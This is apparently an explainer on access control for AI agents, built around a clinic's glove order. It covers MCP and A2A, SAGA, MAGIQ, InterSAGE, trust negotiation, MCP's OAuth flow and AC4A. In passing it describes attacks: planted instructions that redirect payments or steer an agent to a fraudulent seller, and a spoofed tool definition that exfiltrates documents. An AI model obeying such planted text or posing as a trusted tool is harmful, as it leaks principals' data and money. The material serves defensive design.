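# Access control between AI agents, tools and services: two-sided permission checks and cutting off an access in progress

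## The parties to an access and what each of them controls

Access control is the part of computer security that determines who may use a resource, for what purpose, and under which conditions. For example, a file server may open a folder only to the accounts department, and a bank may require a second signature above a certain sum. For most of the field's history, the caller (the party requesting access) was either a person at a keyboard or a program whose steps a developer had written in advance. An AI agent is a newer kind of caller, a program that uses a language model to choose and carry out actions toward a goal someone has given it.

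An agent acts through tools, which are functions or services it can call, such as a database query or a payment. The language model produces only text, which names a tool and gives the values to pass to it. The software around the model makes the call and returns the result to the model. An agent may also deal with another organisation's agent, which has its own tools. In both cases, each side has something to protect and may have reason to refuse the other side, its counterparty.

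### An order for gloves

Suppose a clinic is running short of disposable gloves and asks its purchasing agent to restock. The purchasing agent contacts a distributor's sales agent. It reads the distributor's stock through an inventory tool and lets the sales agent read the clinic's delivery schedule so that the gloves arrive when someone can sign for them. It hires a freight company's agent to carry the boxes and pays through a payment tool. The job takes 40 minutes, and the steps overlap.

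At minute 12, one side withdraws a permission. The clinic might block the sales agent from its delivery schedule, or the distributor might block the purchasing agent from the inventory tool. By then, the sales agent has copied part of the schedule, the freight agent is looking for a van, and a first payment request may have been sent.

| Party | What it protects | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
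| Clinic | Its money, its delivery schedule, the authority it has lent to its agent | The purchasing agent and the software that runs it; the service that holds the schedule |
| Distributor | Its goods, its stock and price records | The sales agent; the inventory tool |
| Freight company | Its vans and its booking calendar | The freight agent; the booking system |
| Payment provider | Its customers' accounts, and itself against claims for wrong payments | The payment tool, including the moment at which money moves |

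A party does not always control what it wants to protect. The clinic pays through a tool that the payment provider runs. It keeps the schedule on its own server, but the distributor also has a copy from the first successful read. If the clinic changes its mind at minute 12, it can close the schedule service by itself, but it has to ask the distributor about the copy and the payment provider about the payment.

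### Whose authority, and what carries it

These programs have no authority of their own. Each acts on the authority of a principal, which is a person or organisation. The purchasing agent's principal is the clinic, and the sales agent's is the distributor. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026), a review of 89 sources, uses "principal" more broadly and orders authority in five layers, from top to bottom: the human user, the organisation that deploys the agent, the main agent, its sub-agents and the tool. This ordering is useful because the upper layers can disagree. For example, a buyer at the clinic may ask for a purchase that clinic policy forbids, which leaves the agent with an instruction it has no authority to carry out.

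A grant is a principal's permission for a named party to do certain things under stated conditions. For example, a grant might let the purchasing agent buy gloves from this distributor, up to a set sum, until six o'clock. In *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, Zhou and Zhang (2026) distinguish a grant from an approval, which is a person's explicit yes to a sensitive step or to a wider grant. They also distinguish it from availability, since an agent can have a tool on its list and be able to call it without being permitted to.

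A caller presents a token, a digital credential, to show that it holds a grant. The token's permissions can differ from the grant's. In one of Zhou and Zhang's examples, a user permits an assistant to send a particular summary to one person, Alice, but the system that issues the token includes only a general permission to send mail. The mail service verifies that the token is genuine and will deliver anything to anybody, because it never received the limits on recipient and content.

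Delegation means passing part of one's authority to another agent, as when a clinic's purchasing agent asks a freight agent to book a van. The authority passed on should narrow at each step. The freight agent needs a pick-up address and a price ceiling, but it doesn't need the clinic's payment token.

A token must pass two checks before it leads to an action, and people often confuse them. Authentication establishes who is calling, and authorization determines whether that caller may take a particular action. If authentication fails, an unknown caller can get in, whereas an authorization failure lets a known caller do more than it should. For example, the purchasing agent can prove that it belongs to the clinic and still have no right to see the prices that the distributor gives a hospital chain.

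A decision also needs a component that can enforce it, so security engineers separate the decision point, which determines whether an action is allowed, from the enforcement point, which can block it. A policy server may decide that the purchasing agent should no longer read stock records, but only the gateway in front of those records can refuse the requests, and the reads continue until the gateway receives the decision. The language model proposes calls but neither authorizes nor blocks them. Surapani and colleagues treat its output as one input to the authorization decision because they assume that models are unreliable at determining their own permissions, not that they are malicious.

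### The two protocols

Many agents reach their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that the AI company Anthropic introduced in November 2024. In the current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host is the application that runs the agent. It keeps the full conversation, handles the user's consent and enforces security policy. Each client inside the host connects to exactly one server, which offers the tools. A server receives only the context it needs and cannot see into other servers. In the glove order, the clinic runs the host and the distributor runs the server in front of its stock records, so each side has a component that can refuse access. Neither side can rely on the other's component. The distributor, for example, cannot check whether the clinic's host enforces anything.

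Until July 2026, an MCP client and server began with a handshake and could keep a session open. The maintainers of the Model Context Protocol (2026) then removed both. Each request now carries its own protocol version and client details, so any copy of the server can answer it. To cut off a caller, a distributor must refuse the next request, because there is no protocol session to close. The same release put the tool's name in the header of each web request, where a gateway can check it without opening the body. These changes affect a lot of software. The maintainers reported close to half a billion downloads a month of the main development kits, and a study cited by Surapani and colleagues counted 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public MCP repositories alone.

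The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) lets one agent hand work to another. Google published it in April 2025 and donated it to the Linux Foundation that June. According to *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026), version 1.0 was frozen in March 2026, and in August the project moved into the Agentic AI Foundation, which also houses MCP. An agent that accepts work publishes an Agent Card, a small file with its identity, skills, address and authentication requirements. The client agent sends that agent a message and usually gets back a task, which has an identifier and moves through states such as working, completed or rejected.

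In A2A, the remote agent is opaque to the client. The client receives the agent's card, states and results, but cannot see the model, memory or tools behind them. This suits the distributor, whose methods stay private, but the clinic cannot observe whether the sales agent has stopped using a copied schedule and has only the agent's report to go on.

A2A Protocol's *A2A and MCP* recommends MCP for tools and A2A for agents. In its example, a repair shop's mechanic agent runs a diagnostic scanner over MCP and asks a parts supplier's agent for a part over A2A. The glove order follows the same pattern, but A2A doesn't cover everything the order needs. Ghumare notes in the second part of the guide that payment authorization runs in a separate layer beside the protocol. Engineers at the data company Eon, who put three of their own agents behind A2A, reported in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What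 We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* that the protocol does not carry the identity of the person asking. The distributor may therefore have good proof that the clinic's agent is calling but no proof of which employee wanted the gloves.

### Why one check at the start is too little

Conventional systems often check a caller once, at login, and give it a fixed set of privileges. Shi, Du and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a survey of agent security, attribute this practice to the assumption that software, once admitted, follows the logic its developers wrote. Agents do not fit this assumption. For example, permission to read email allows an agent both to summarise meeting notes and to pick out password-reset links, and which it does may depend on what the messages contain.

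Shi and colleagues also prove, by reduction from the halting problem, that no procedure can decide in advance, for every possible agent, whether it will stay within a fixed set of permissions. They conclude that static access control in general is inadequate, which seems too strong. A gate that examines each action as it arrives can block a forbidden action without predicting it, whatever led up to it. Their concern does hold for harmful plans that begin with a permitted action, because such a gate cannot recognise that action as the first step.

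Zhou and Zhang contrast agents with older distributed systems, where developers fix the sequence of calls in code. An agent puts the sequence together while it works, from text that mixes instructions with whatever it has found. Zhou and Zhang identify three difficulties that result.

The principal grants authority before the plan is complete. When the clinic asks for gloves, nobody has yet listed the calls the purchasing agent will make to buy them. If the usual size is out of stock, the agent may try a second warehouse or send the clinic's order history to an outside price-comparison service. Both serve the goal, but the second also discloses clinic data to a new party, and permission to buy gloves does not necessarily cover that. The grant has to leave the agent room to find useful steps while still limiting what it may do, even at steps nobody could list when the job began.

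Information can influence a decision without granting authority. A line in the stock record about the warehouse closing at noon is a good reason to hurry, but a line in the same record directing payment to a new bank account is a request from a source with no authority to make it. Both reach the model as text in the same context. Telling them apart requires a record of where each piece of information came from and which decisions its source may influence. A check at minute 0 cannot do this because it runs before any of the text has arrived.

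The remaining difficulty is concurrent work and delayed effects. An effect is a change outside the agent, such as a sent email or a captured payment, and it may happen long after the call that caused it. The freight agent can continue booking a van after the purchasing agent has dropped the order. The sales agent still has its copy of the schedule after the schedule is closed. If a payment request times out and the purchasing agent tries again, the clinic may pay twice. The opening check could have been correct in each of these cases. Rechecking the permission during the job would catch some of them, but not a payment request that the clinic has already sent.

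### Refusing, pausing, revoking and undoing

"Cutting off" an agent can mean several different acts. Suppose the clinic decides at minute 12 that it no longer wants the sales agent to have access to its delivery schedule.

A service can refuse an access by blocking a request before it runs. For example, the schedule service can return an error to the sales agent's next read. A refusal applies only to that request. The grant may still be in force, the sales agent may send another request, and earlier successful reads are unaffected. In A2A, an agent can similarly refuse a whole job by putting the task into the rejected state.

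A pause stops work that is meant to resume. An A2A task can pause to wait for further input or for an authorization that the remote agent lacks. Ghumare reports that, under the specification, an agent must not treat the authorization-required state as permission for any operation. Authority can also be paused. Surapani and colleagues describe a lifecycle in which an agent's identity is registered, active, suspended or retired, and a suspended identity can return to use. Each kind of pause affects only the task or identity it is applied to. If the sales agent's task stops to wait for an answer, the freight agent's separate task keeps running.

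Revocation withdraws a grant before it would have ended, so the grant can no longer authorize later requests. Zhou and Zhang point out that revoking a caller's credential does not cancel a request the caller has already submitted; the service executing the request has to cooperate to cancel it. Revocation also does not stop the agent. Halting a running task is an interruption, a separate act that may leave the grant in place and can fail. A client may ask a remote agent to cancel a task, but A2A Protocol's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* guarantees only an attempt, since the task may already have finished or reached a stage at which the agent does not support cancellation.

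Undoing applies to effects that have already happened or have passed their commit point, after which they go ahead without any further permission check. The clinic can ask for a refund or return the gloves, but it cannot reverse the disclosure of its schedule to the distributor. Zhou and Zhang count disclosures to outsiders among the things that no compensating action reverses. Where undoing is possible, it takes a new action that needs its own permission. If the clinic revokes all of the purchasing agent's permissions at the payment tool, the agent can no longer request the refund, and someone with a separate grant has to do it.

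## How two agents decide whether to deal with each other

It is safest for an agent to refuse a counterparty before an exchange opens, because it has not yet disclosed anything. An exchange opens only if the caller's policy accepts the receiver and the receiver's policy accepts the caller. If a distributor is willing to sell to a clinic but is not on the clinic's list of suppliers, the exchange should not open. When both policies accept, their limits may still differ. If the clinic permits 20 messages and the distributor permits 50, the exchange should stop at 20.

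A person buying from a web shop applies the same rule informally. The shop checks the customer's login and card, and the customer judges whether the shop seems honest. If the purchasing agent's language model made that judgment, it would be based partly on text that the counterparty wrote, so the clinic needs a policy that a separate component applies.

To apply a policy, each side needs to know the other agent's identity, its principal, the purpose of the exchange and the limits on it. The distributor wants to know that the caller is the clinic's purchasing agent, that the clinic will take responsibility for the order, that the agent wants a price for gloves rather than the whole price list, and how many requests to expect. The clinic wants similar facts about the sales agent, including why it needs the delivery schedule. Cryptography can show that a caller holds a particular private key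 and that a named person vouched for that key. A component can enforce limits by counting requests and tracking time. Purpose is harder to verify, because a signature proves who declared it but doesn't prevent the sales agent from using the schedule for something else.

### What an A2A card settles

An A2A client starts from the receiver's Agent Card, which it fetches from a standard web address. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, every card must give a name, a description, a version, the interfaces for reaching the agent, its capabilities, the input and output types it handles, and its skills. The provider's name, the authentication methods and a signature are optional, so a valid card can leave out who runs the agent.

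Version 1.0 made stronger checks possible. *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0* lists support for mutual TLS, in which both ends of an encrypted connection present certificates, and a standard way to verify a card's signature. A valid signature shows that nobody has altered the card since the key's owner signed it, but not that the agent has the skills listed on the card.

The client then goes through the receiver's interfaces in order of preference and stops if it can use none of them, according to the Agentic AI Foundation. It checks the server's certificate, and the server checks the client's credentials on every request. A receiver can also keep a fuller card for authenticated callers, who fetch it through a separate operation in Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1*. The distributor might mention medical supplies on its public card and describe its trade-price service only on the fuller one.

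A2A leaves the parties to decide whether to deal with each other. *InterSAGE* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) points out that the specification does not yet standardise identities for agents or trust between organisations, and *MAGIQ* (Avizheh, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) adds that it has no mechanism for enforcing policies. The distributor can demand a credential through A2A, but it has to write and enforce its own rule about which clinics to serve, and the clinic has to do the same for distributors.

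### SAGA and the receiver's contact policy

*SAGA* (Syros, Suri and colleagues, 2025) proposes a central service, the Provider, that registers users and agents and hands out the keys one agent needs to contact another. A user is the person who owns an agent, so the clinic and the distributor would each act through an employee. Below, the purchasing agent is the caller and the sales agent is the receiver.

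The distributor's employee opens an account with the Provider under an email address, using a certificate that ties the address to a cryptographic key. An outside identity service confirms that the applicant is human, which keeps agents from enrolling other agents. The employee then registers the sales agent by submitting its name, device, network address and several public keys. The agent keeps the matching private keys. One key pair secures connections, another is a long-term key pair for access control, and the rest are one-time keys. The employee signs the record. The Provider checks the signatures and returns its own signature, which the agent can later show to others as proof of registration. The clinic registers its purchasing agent in the same way.

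During registration, the employee also writes a contact policy, a list of rules about who may call the sales agent and how many one-time keys each caller may have. In an example from Syros and colleagues, the policy gives 15 keys to Alice's calendar agent, 10 to any other calendar agent at her company, and 25 to any other agent there. The most specific rule applies, so Alice's calendar agent gets 15 keys even though the broadest rule allows 25. The Provider refuses a caller that matches no rule, and a user can block a particular agent by setting its key budget to −1.

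To make contact, the purchasing agent asks the Provider for the sales agent's details. The Provider finds the rule that applies and checks that the purchasing agent has keys left in its budget. It then releases one single-use key with the signed record and deducts one from the budget. Syros and colleagues chose to release one key at a time so that an attacker who takes over the purchasing agent cannot find a stock of keys.

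The purchasing agent verifies the signatures on the record, including the one on the one-time key. The two agents open an encrypted connection and check each other's certificates, and the sales agent verifies the Provider's signature on the purchasing agent's record. They then derive a shared key by a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties arrive at the same secret without sending it. In its basic form, both use a public number g and a large prime p. The purchasing agent has a long-term secret x and a public key gˣ mod p, and the sales agent has a one-time secret y and a public key gʸ mod p. The purchasing agent raises the sales agent's public key to the power x, the sales agent raises the purchasing agent's to the power y, and both get gˣʸ mod p. The Provider, or anyone else who has seen only the public keys, has no practical way to compute the result. SAGA's implementation does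 the same with elliptic curves.

The sales agent now creates an access token and encrypts it under the shared key. The token contains a random number, the time of issue, an expiry time, a maximum number of requests and the caller's public access-control key. The purchasing agent attaches the token to every request. Each time, the sales agent checks that it issued the token to this caller, that the token has not expired and that the caller has requests left. The sales agent's software therefore enforces access, and the Provider takes no part in the conversation. When the token runs out, the purchasing agent must get another one-time key from the Provider, and the contact policy applies again. The expiry time and request limit so also limit how long a compromised caller can continue. Syros and colleagues intend each token for one task, but the token has no field for the task, so restricting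 it to one task depends on the agents discarding it when the work is done.

### The cost and the protection

The main cost is the trip to the Provider. If r is the round-trip time, t the time for the cryptography, m the number of requests and Q the number of requests per token, the total delay is

(r + t) × ⌈m / Q⌉

where the half-brackets mean rounding up. Syros and colleagues measured t at 7 milliseconds. With a round trip of, say, 150 milliseconds, 100 requests would cost 15.7 seconds if each needed a new token and 1.57 seconds if a token covered ten.

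SAGA adds little to the total time of a task because language models are slow. In one test, two agents searched email for expenses and wrote a report. With one agent in Asia, the other in Europe and the Provider on the US west coast, the task took about 28 seconds without SAGA, and SAGA added 0.165 seconds. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2026), who presented the system at the NDSS security conference, put the overhead below 0.6% of task time and estimated that a Provider with its database split into seven parts could serve about 270 million agents. That estimate depends on how long tokens last, because agents with short-lived tokens contact the Provider more often.

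For the conference version, Syros and colleagues modelled the protocol in ProVerif and Verifpal, two programs that check cryptographic protocols for flaws. They proved that registration and communication are authentic and that communication stays secret, against an attacker who can intercept and fabricate messages but cannot break the cryptography. They also tried eight attacks. Seven failed outright:

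- calling without a valid certificate
- calling without a key or token
- using an expired or exhausted token
- borrowing another agent's identity
- using a token issued to another agent
- calling despite the contact policy
- registering copies of oneself

In the eighth attack, a malicious agent had a valid token, and the receiver accepted its requests until the token ran out. The conference slides list this attack as mitigated too, though SAGA only limits how much the agent can do.

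That case may be the most relevant one for the clinic. The slides exclude defence against prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in text that an agent reads. A purchasing agent that follows planted instructions is still the clinic's agent, with genuine keys and token. SAGA also cannot tell the registered program from another that has obtained its keys, although the impostor gains only the registered agent's access.

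### What the caller is left to check

SAGA enforces only the receiving agent's contact policy. When the clinic's purchasing agent calls the distributor's sales agent, the Provider checks the distributor's policy but not the clinic's, which covers agents that call the clinic. The purchasing agent does receive signed evidence of who registered the sales agent and at what address, which establishes that agent's identity and principal. The protocol does not check whether the clinic wants to deal with that principal.

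Suppose a planted line on a web page directs the purchasing agent to a fraudulent glove seller. The seller has registered under its own name, and its contact policy allows everyone, so the Provider releases a key, every signature verifies, and the agents begin to talk. To prevent this, the clinic would need its own list of permitted suppliers, and the software around the model would have to check that list before contacting the Provider.

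The token also counts only the purchasing agent's requests. The sales agent's replies need no token, and a reply can contain a question. The sales agent could ask which days the stockroom is unattended, and SAGA would give the clinic no way to limit the number of such questions. These gaps would be less serious if users trusted each other, as the conference slides describe, but a clinic cannot assume it can trust a supplier its agent has just found.

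### MAGIQ: two lists and the smaller budget

MAGIQ, which shares two authors with SAGA, gives each agent one list of agents it may contact and another of agents that may contact it. Before giving the purchasing agent any details, the Provider checks that both the clinic's policy and the distributor's policy permit the call. The Provider then signs an authorization, which the purchasing agent presents to the sales agent. The fraudulent glove seller would fail this check because it is not on the clinic's list.

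Users also set budgets for the number of sessions, the number of messages per session and the time an agent may stay active. When both agents are honest, the smaller message budget and the shorter time budget apply. If the clinic allows 20 messages in 30 minutes and the distributor allows 50 messages in 15 minutes, the session ends after 20 messages or 15 minutes, whichever comes first.

MAGIQ counts messages with hash chains. A hash function turns any input into a short value and is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. For a budget of three messages, an agent picks a starting value s₀ and computes s₁ = H(s₀), s₂ = H(s₁) and s₃ = H(s₂). Its user signs s₃, and both agents then know that value. The agent sends s₂ with its first message, and the other agent checks that H(s₂) gives s₃. The second message carries s₁ and the third s₀, after which the agent has no values left to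 send. MAGIQ also includes the session and the recipient in each step so that an agent cannot use the same chain twice. Both agents have a chain, so the clinic's side can count the sales agent's replies as well.

These limits hold as long as one of the two agents is honest, because an honest agent rejects a message without a valid next value. The time limit is weaker because, if the sales agent is corrupt, only the clinic's 30-minute limit applies, and the purchasing agent has to track it with a reliable clock. Two corrupt agents could ignore both budgets. Avizheh and colleagues prove MAGIQ's security for agents that an attacker has corrupted before the protocol begins. The proof does not cover an honest agent that a planted instruction corrupts during a session.

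MAGIQ resists attacks by future quantum computers, which could break SAGA's Diffie-Hellman exchange. Registration is slower as a result, because MAGIQ's signature scheme computes a large set of keys in advance. Registering a user or an agent takes about 36 seconds on the user's side, compared with a few milliseconds in SAGA. After registration, MAGIQ is almost as fast as SAGA, with Avizheh and colleagues measuring an overhead of 0.176 seconds in the same email test, compared with SAGA's 0.165.

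### InterSAGE: agents that examine each other

In InterSAGE, each agent has an Agent Identity Card signed by a Global Agent Registry. The card ties the agent's public key to its developer, its code, its operator and the setting it runs in. It also fixes the largest set of permissions the agent may ever use. A separate component, the kernel, keeps the private key and signs for the agent, so the language model never handles the key.

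The agents prove themselves by challenge and response. The purchasing agent's kernel looks up both cards and checks with the registry that they are valid. It generates a random number, signs it and sends the number and signature to the sales agent's kernel. That kernel verifies the signature against the public key on the purchasing agent's card and replies with a signed random number of its own. If both signatures are good, the session receives the permissions

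policy ∩ (caller's maximum ∩ receiver's maximum)

where ∩ means "what these sets have in common" and "policy" is whatever the receiver's own rules grant this caller. The distributor's rules might require a trusted developer, for instance, or a minimum standard of identity checking. Each kernel then issues a token that expires after a set time.

The exchange seems to have two weaknesses as Zou and colleagues describe it. In a standard challenge and response, the party doing the checking chooses the number to be signed, so an old recording is useless. Here each kernel signs a number it chose itself, and the signature does not specify a recipient. An eavesdropper might therefore pass the purchasing agent's signed number to a third agent within the 60 seconds before it expires. The kernels also compute a shared secret from the two numbers and the two signatures, all of which they have sent over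 the network. An encrypted connection would hide these from outsiders, but then the secret is only as safe as that connection. *InterSAGE* is a position paper and leaves the detailed proofs and all performance measurements to later work.

The intersection of permissions can also exclude the ones a deal needs. The clinic and the distributor do business because their agents can do different things. If only the purchasing agent may pay and only the sales agent may query stock, the intersection includes neither permission. The formula suits broad permissions that both agents are likely to have, such as network access.

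InterSAGE authenticates both sides, but only the receiver has a policy on whom to accept. The caller gets better evidence than in SAGA, because every skill or tool the sales agent advertises comes with a signed credential from its supplier. The purchasing agent can check who issued the credential, whether it belongs to this sales agent, whether it fits the agent's permissions and whether it is still valid. The clinic still has to decide what evidence is good enough and enforce that decision itself.

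### Trusting the party in the middle

All three proposals depend on an organisation that neither the clinic nor the distributor controls.

| System | Whose policy the system applies | What the central party does | What the designers assume about it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAGA | The receiver's | Checks the contact policy and releases one-time keys | It follows the protocol, though it may watch who contacts whom |
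| MAGIQ | Both sides' | Checks both contact lists and signs the authorization | The same, and it stays available |
| InterSAGE | The receiver's, after both agents prove their identity | Signs identity cards and records which ones are revoked | It is honest, and nobody has stolen its main signing key |

Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) show in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries* that a compromised SAGA Provider can let unauthorized agents through. A version built to withstand this handles the most common requests at only about 1% of the original rate. Monitoring the Provider keeps about 95% of the speed and auditing it keeps about 85%, but both methods detect misconduct only after it has begun.

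Both companies must register with the same Provider or registry before their agents can meet, so a clinic looking for a new supplier at short notice may find that the supplier is registered with a different one or with none.

### When neither side will go first

The two agents can get stuck even after proving their identities. Suppose the distributor offers trade credit only to callers that show a credit reference. The clinic treats its credit reference as confidential and shows it only to dealers authorised by the glove manufacturer. The distributor has a dealer certificate, but the certificate lists its sales territory and discount level, so the distributor shows it only to licensed clinics. If each agent insists that the other go first, the exchange never starts, although each would have accepted the other.

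Researchers began working on this problem around 2000 under the name automated trust negotiation, which Winsborough and Li (2006) describe as cautious, step-by-step disclosure by both sides. One use that Winsborough, Seamons and Jones considered in *Automated Trust Negotiation* was a software agent seeking new suppliers of commodity goods for an owner that might not want strangers to know its needs.

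They trace the deadlock to a policy that treats all of a party's credentials alike. If the clinic demands the same proof before showing anything, every request from the distributor produces the same counter-request. They propose giving each credential its own release policy, which states what the other side must show first. The exchange starts with credentials that are harmless enough to show anyone. The parties then take turns, and each disclosure may allow the other side to release more credentials.

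In the glove order, the clinic will show its business registration to anyone and its operating licence to licensed medical wholesalers. The distributor will show its wholesale licence to any registered business. Under these rules, the negotiation takes five messages.

| Message | Sender | Credential | What had to come first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Purchasing agent | Business registration | Nothing |
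| 2 | Sales agent | Medical wholesale licence | Business registration |
| 3 | Purchasing agent | Clinic operating licence | Medical wholesale licence |
| 4 | Sales agent | Manufacturer's dealer certificate | Clinic operating licence |
| 5 | Purchasing agent | Credit reference | Manufacturer's dealer certificate |

Message 4 satisfies the policy of the clinic, which wants an authorised dealer because it is worried about counterfeit gloves. Message 5 satisfies the distributor's policy, and the account opens. Neither side has shown a credential before seeing what it required.

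How much the parties reveal depends on their strategy. Under what Winsborough and colleagues call an eager strategy, a party sends every credential as soon as the other side has unlocked it. This is simple, but it reveals more than the deal requires. If the clinic also has a permit to store controlled drugs and would show it to any medical wholesaler, it sends the permit with message 3, even though the glove sale doesn't require it.

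Under a parsimonious strategy, the parties send requests first and disclose only what answers them. The distributor asks for a credit reference, the clinic replies by asking for a dealer certificate, and the requests continue back to the business registration. The parties then disclose the credentials in the order of the table, without disclosing the drug permit. However, the requests themselves can reveal information. When the clinic answers a request for a credit reference by asking for a dealer certificate, the distributor can guess that the clinic has a credit reference.

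Winsborough and colleagues show that both strategies succeed whenever the release policies allow success, but sometimes the policies make it impossible. For example, if the distributor withheld its wholesale licence until it had seen the credit reference, each remaining credential would require another to be disclosed first, in a circle, and no order of disclosure would work. One side would have to relax a policy, or a person would have to phone the other side.

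A failed negotiation can also reveal sensitive credentials. If the distributor has no dealer certificate, the clinic ends the talks after message 3, but by then each side has shown the other a licence it doesn't show to everyone. A credential may also contain more than the other side needs. Jiangtao Li and colleagues note that traditional trust negotiation sends a credential whole, so a credit reference might reveal the clinic's bank and borrowing limit when the distributor only needs to know that the clinic's credit is good.

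The clinic and the distributor can use different strategies as long as they follow a common procedure. In *Interoperable Strategies in Automated Trust Negotiation*, Yu, Winslett and Seamons call this procedure a negotiation protocol. It fixes the order of the messages and the kinds of information in them, while each party uses its own strategy to decide what to disclose.

Winsborough and colleagues also place the release decision outside the application. Each side has a security agent, which is ordinary software that applies the release policies. The distributor's service is reachable only through its security agent, so a caller cannot bypass the negotiation. This arrangement suits language models well, because if the purchasing agent's model could send the credit reference itself, a persuasive message from the sales agent might be enough to obtain it early. When a separate component holds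 the credit reference, the model can request its release, but the component sends it only after receiving and verifying the dealer certificate.

A2A's public and extended cards amount to one stage of such a negotiation, and only on the receiver's side. After the caller authenticates, the receiver shows it the extended card, which has more detail. The clinic and the distributor would have to agree on their own messages for the other stages.

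## How an agent and a tool or service check each other

A tool cannot take part in a trust negotiation because it only receives requests and returns answers, so other software has to do the checking. The server in front of the distributor's inventory tool checks the purchasing agent, and the clinic's host checks the tool. MCP specifies the server's check in detail, but for the host's check there are mostly research proposals.

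### From the first request to an accepted token

MCP's authorization rules build on OAuth 2.1, a standard that lets a program use a person's account without learning the password. In the glove order, the MCP client in the clinic's host requests access to the stock records, and the distributor's MCP server controls access to them. An authorization server, which the distributor or another company may run, issues the tokens. A clinic employee who has an account with the distributor consents to the access.

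Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) sets out the exchange. When the client has no token yet, it runs as follows:

1. The client asks for the stock records. The server refuses with the status code 401 and a link to a file about itself. It should also name the scope the request needs, a scope being a category of permission such as "stock:read".
2. The client reads the file, which lists the authorization servers the distributor trusts, and looks up how to reach one of them.
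3. The client identifies itself. If nobody has registered it there in advance, it can give a web address where the authorization server finds a description of the client.
4. The client generates a random secret. It then opens the employee's browser at the authorization server and passes along a hash of the secret, the scopes it wants and the address of the MCP server where it will use the token.
5. The employee logs in and agrees. The authorization server sends a one-time code back through the browser.
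6. The client checks which authorization server the code came from, then sends back the code together with the secret itself. The authorization server hashes the secret, compares the result with the earlier hash and returns an access token.
7. The client repeats its original request with the token attached. The MCP server checks that the token is valid, has not expired and was meant for this server, and then answers.

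Somebody who intercepts the code in step 5 cannot exchange it for a token without the secret. The server address in step 4 protects the token itself. Without the address, a dishonest server could use the clinic's token at any other server that trusts the same authorization server and checks tokens carelessly. Dissanayaka (2026) gives this protection the most weight in *The Anatomy of MCP Authorization*. MCP requires clients to send the address and servers to check it, but according to its security rules, this works only if the authorization server supports it (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

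An MCP server must not forward the clinic's token to another service. If the inventory server needs figures from a warehouse company, it has to get its own token from that company, so the employee's consent applies only to the server it was given for.

The check at the start of step 6 became mandatory in July 2026. It prevents the client from sending a code from an honest authorization server to a dishonest one. But for now, authorization servers should include their name in the response but don't have to. If a server neither sends its name nor advertises that it will, the client goes ahead without the check.

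The client attaches the token to every later request, and the server validates it each time. If the purchasing agent has permission only to read stock but tries to place an order, the server should return a 403 code and name the missing scope. The client can then request a new token from the authorization server, which is called step-up authorization, but should give up after a few failed attempts. It requests its earlier scopes along with the new one so that it keeps the permissions it still needs. As a result, each new token tends to be broader than the last, even when the agent no longer needs the earlier permissions.

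An MCP server may skip all of this and accept callers without any authorization. One that runs as a local program should instead take its credentials from its machine's settings.

### What the token tells the distributor

By step 7, the distributor knows that an authorization server it trusts issued the token for this server, with certain scopes, and that an account holder agreed. It doesn't know whether the employee still wants the gloves. As Dissanayaka points out, OAuth records consent once, and the agent may act on it hundreds of calls later. The token also stays valid if the agent starts following planted instructions, as SAGA's tokens do.

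The identifier from step 3 also describes the client software but doesn't prove which running copy is calling. A scope such as "orders:write" doesn't specify how many boxes the clinic agreed to buy. Step-up authorization involves a person again, but only to approve another broad scope, and a busy employee may approve it because the agent asked.

### From a call to the permissions it needs

*AC4A* (Sharma and Grossman, 2026) proposes a finer check. In its main example, a user who wants an agent to add one event to a calendar usually has to give it access to the whole calendar. The clinic's delivery schedule raises the same problem. The sales agent needs to see when someone can sign for the gloves, but the clinic may not want to show it the rest of the year.

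In AC4A, a permission combines a set of resources with an action. A calendar application, for example, arranges its resources as a tree in which years contain months and months contain days. "Year(2026)::Month(January), read" lets an agent read January 2026 and every day in it. The application also supplies two functions. The permission function takes a call's name and arguments and returns sufficient permissions for it. For a call that fetches events from 1 to 31 January 2024, it returns read permission for January 2024. The other function, resource_difference, subtracts what the agent has from what it needs.

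AC4A intercepts each call and subtracts the agent's permissions one after another. It allows the call only if nothing remains. Suppose the sales agent may read January 2026 and asks for everything from 1 January to 15 February. The permission function could return those 46 days or round up to two whole months. With rounding, the calculation is

{January, February} − {January} = {February}

and AC4A refuses the call. The user's dashboard shows February as the missing part. Rounding keeps the function simple, but it can also refuse a legitimate call. An agent with permission for exactly those 46 days would fail, because the function asks for all of February.

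The larger risk is that the function requires too little permission for a call. AC4A cannot independently check what a call touches. If the function returns January for a call that reads until mid-February, AC4A allows the call with permission for January only. Sharma and Grossman's sample function seems to contain such a mistake. It infers the action from words in the call's name: "create" or "add" means creating, "update" or "edit" means writing, and anything else means reading. A call named "delete_event" would therefore need only read permission, although their definition counts deletion as writing.

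For agents that use a browser, AC4A hides the parts of a page that the agent has no permission to see. A configuration file links page elements to permissions, and elements that match no entry stay visible, including any that somebody forgot to list. For calls, however, an application can make its permission function refuse any that nobody has mapped.

Withdrawing a permission may not remove the access it granted if another permission overlaps it. If the clinic first grants permission for October and later for all of 2026, removing the October permission has no effect because the 2026 permission still covers that month. Under AC4A, the user has to notice the overlap.

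After a refusal, the agent can respond in one of four modes:

- **Ask:** the agent asks the user for the missing permission.
- **Skip:** the agent suggests a way around the resource or asks how to proceed.
- **Infer:** a language model works out the missing permission, and the user confirms it.
- **YOLO:** a language model works out the missing permission, and the system grants it without asking.

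The mode is part of the agent's system prompt, the standing instructions from its developer or user. A confused agent might therefore ignore Ask or Skip, but AC4A's code would still block the call. YOLO removes that protection, and Sharma and Grossman say it offers no security beyond a log. Infer still involves a person, though planted text could influence the permission that the person sees.

### Checking the tool, and checking it again

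An agent's check of a tool begins with the tool's definition, which contains its name, a description and the inputs it accepts. Whoever runs the server writes the definition, and the model reads it when choosing tools. *ETDI* (Bhatt, Narajala and Habler, 2025) describes how an attacker could offer a tool that copies the definition of a trusted document scanner. If the user or the model picks the attacker's tool, it sends every document to the attacker and reports that it found no personal data.

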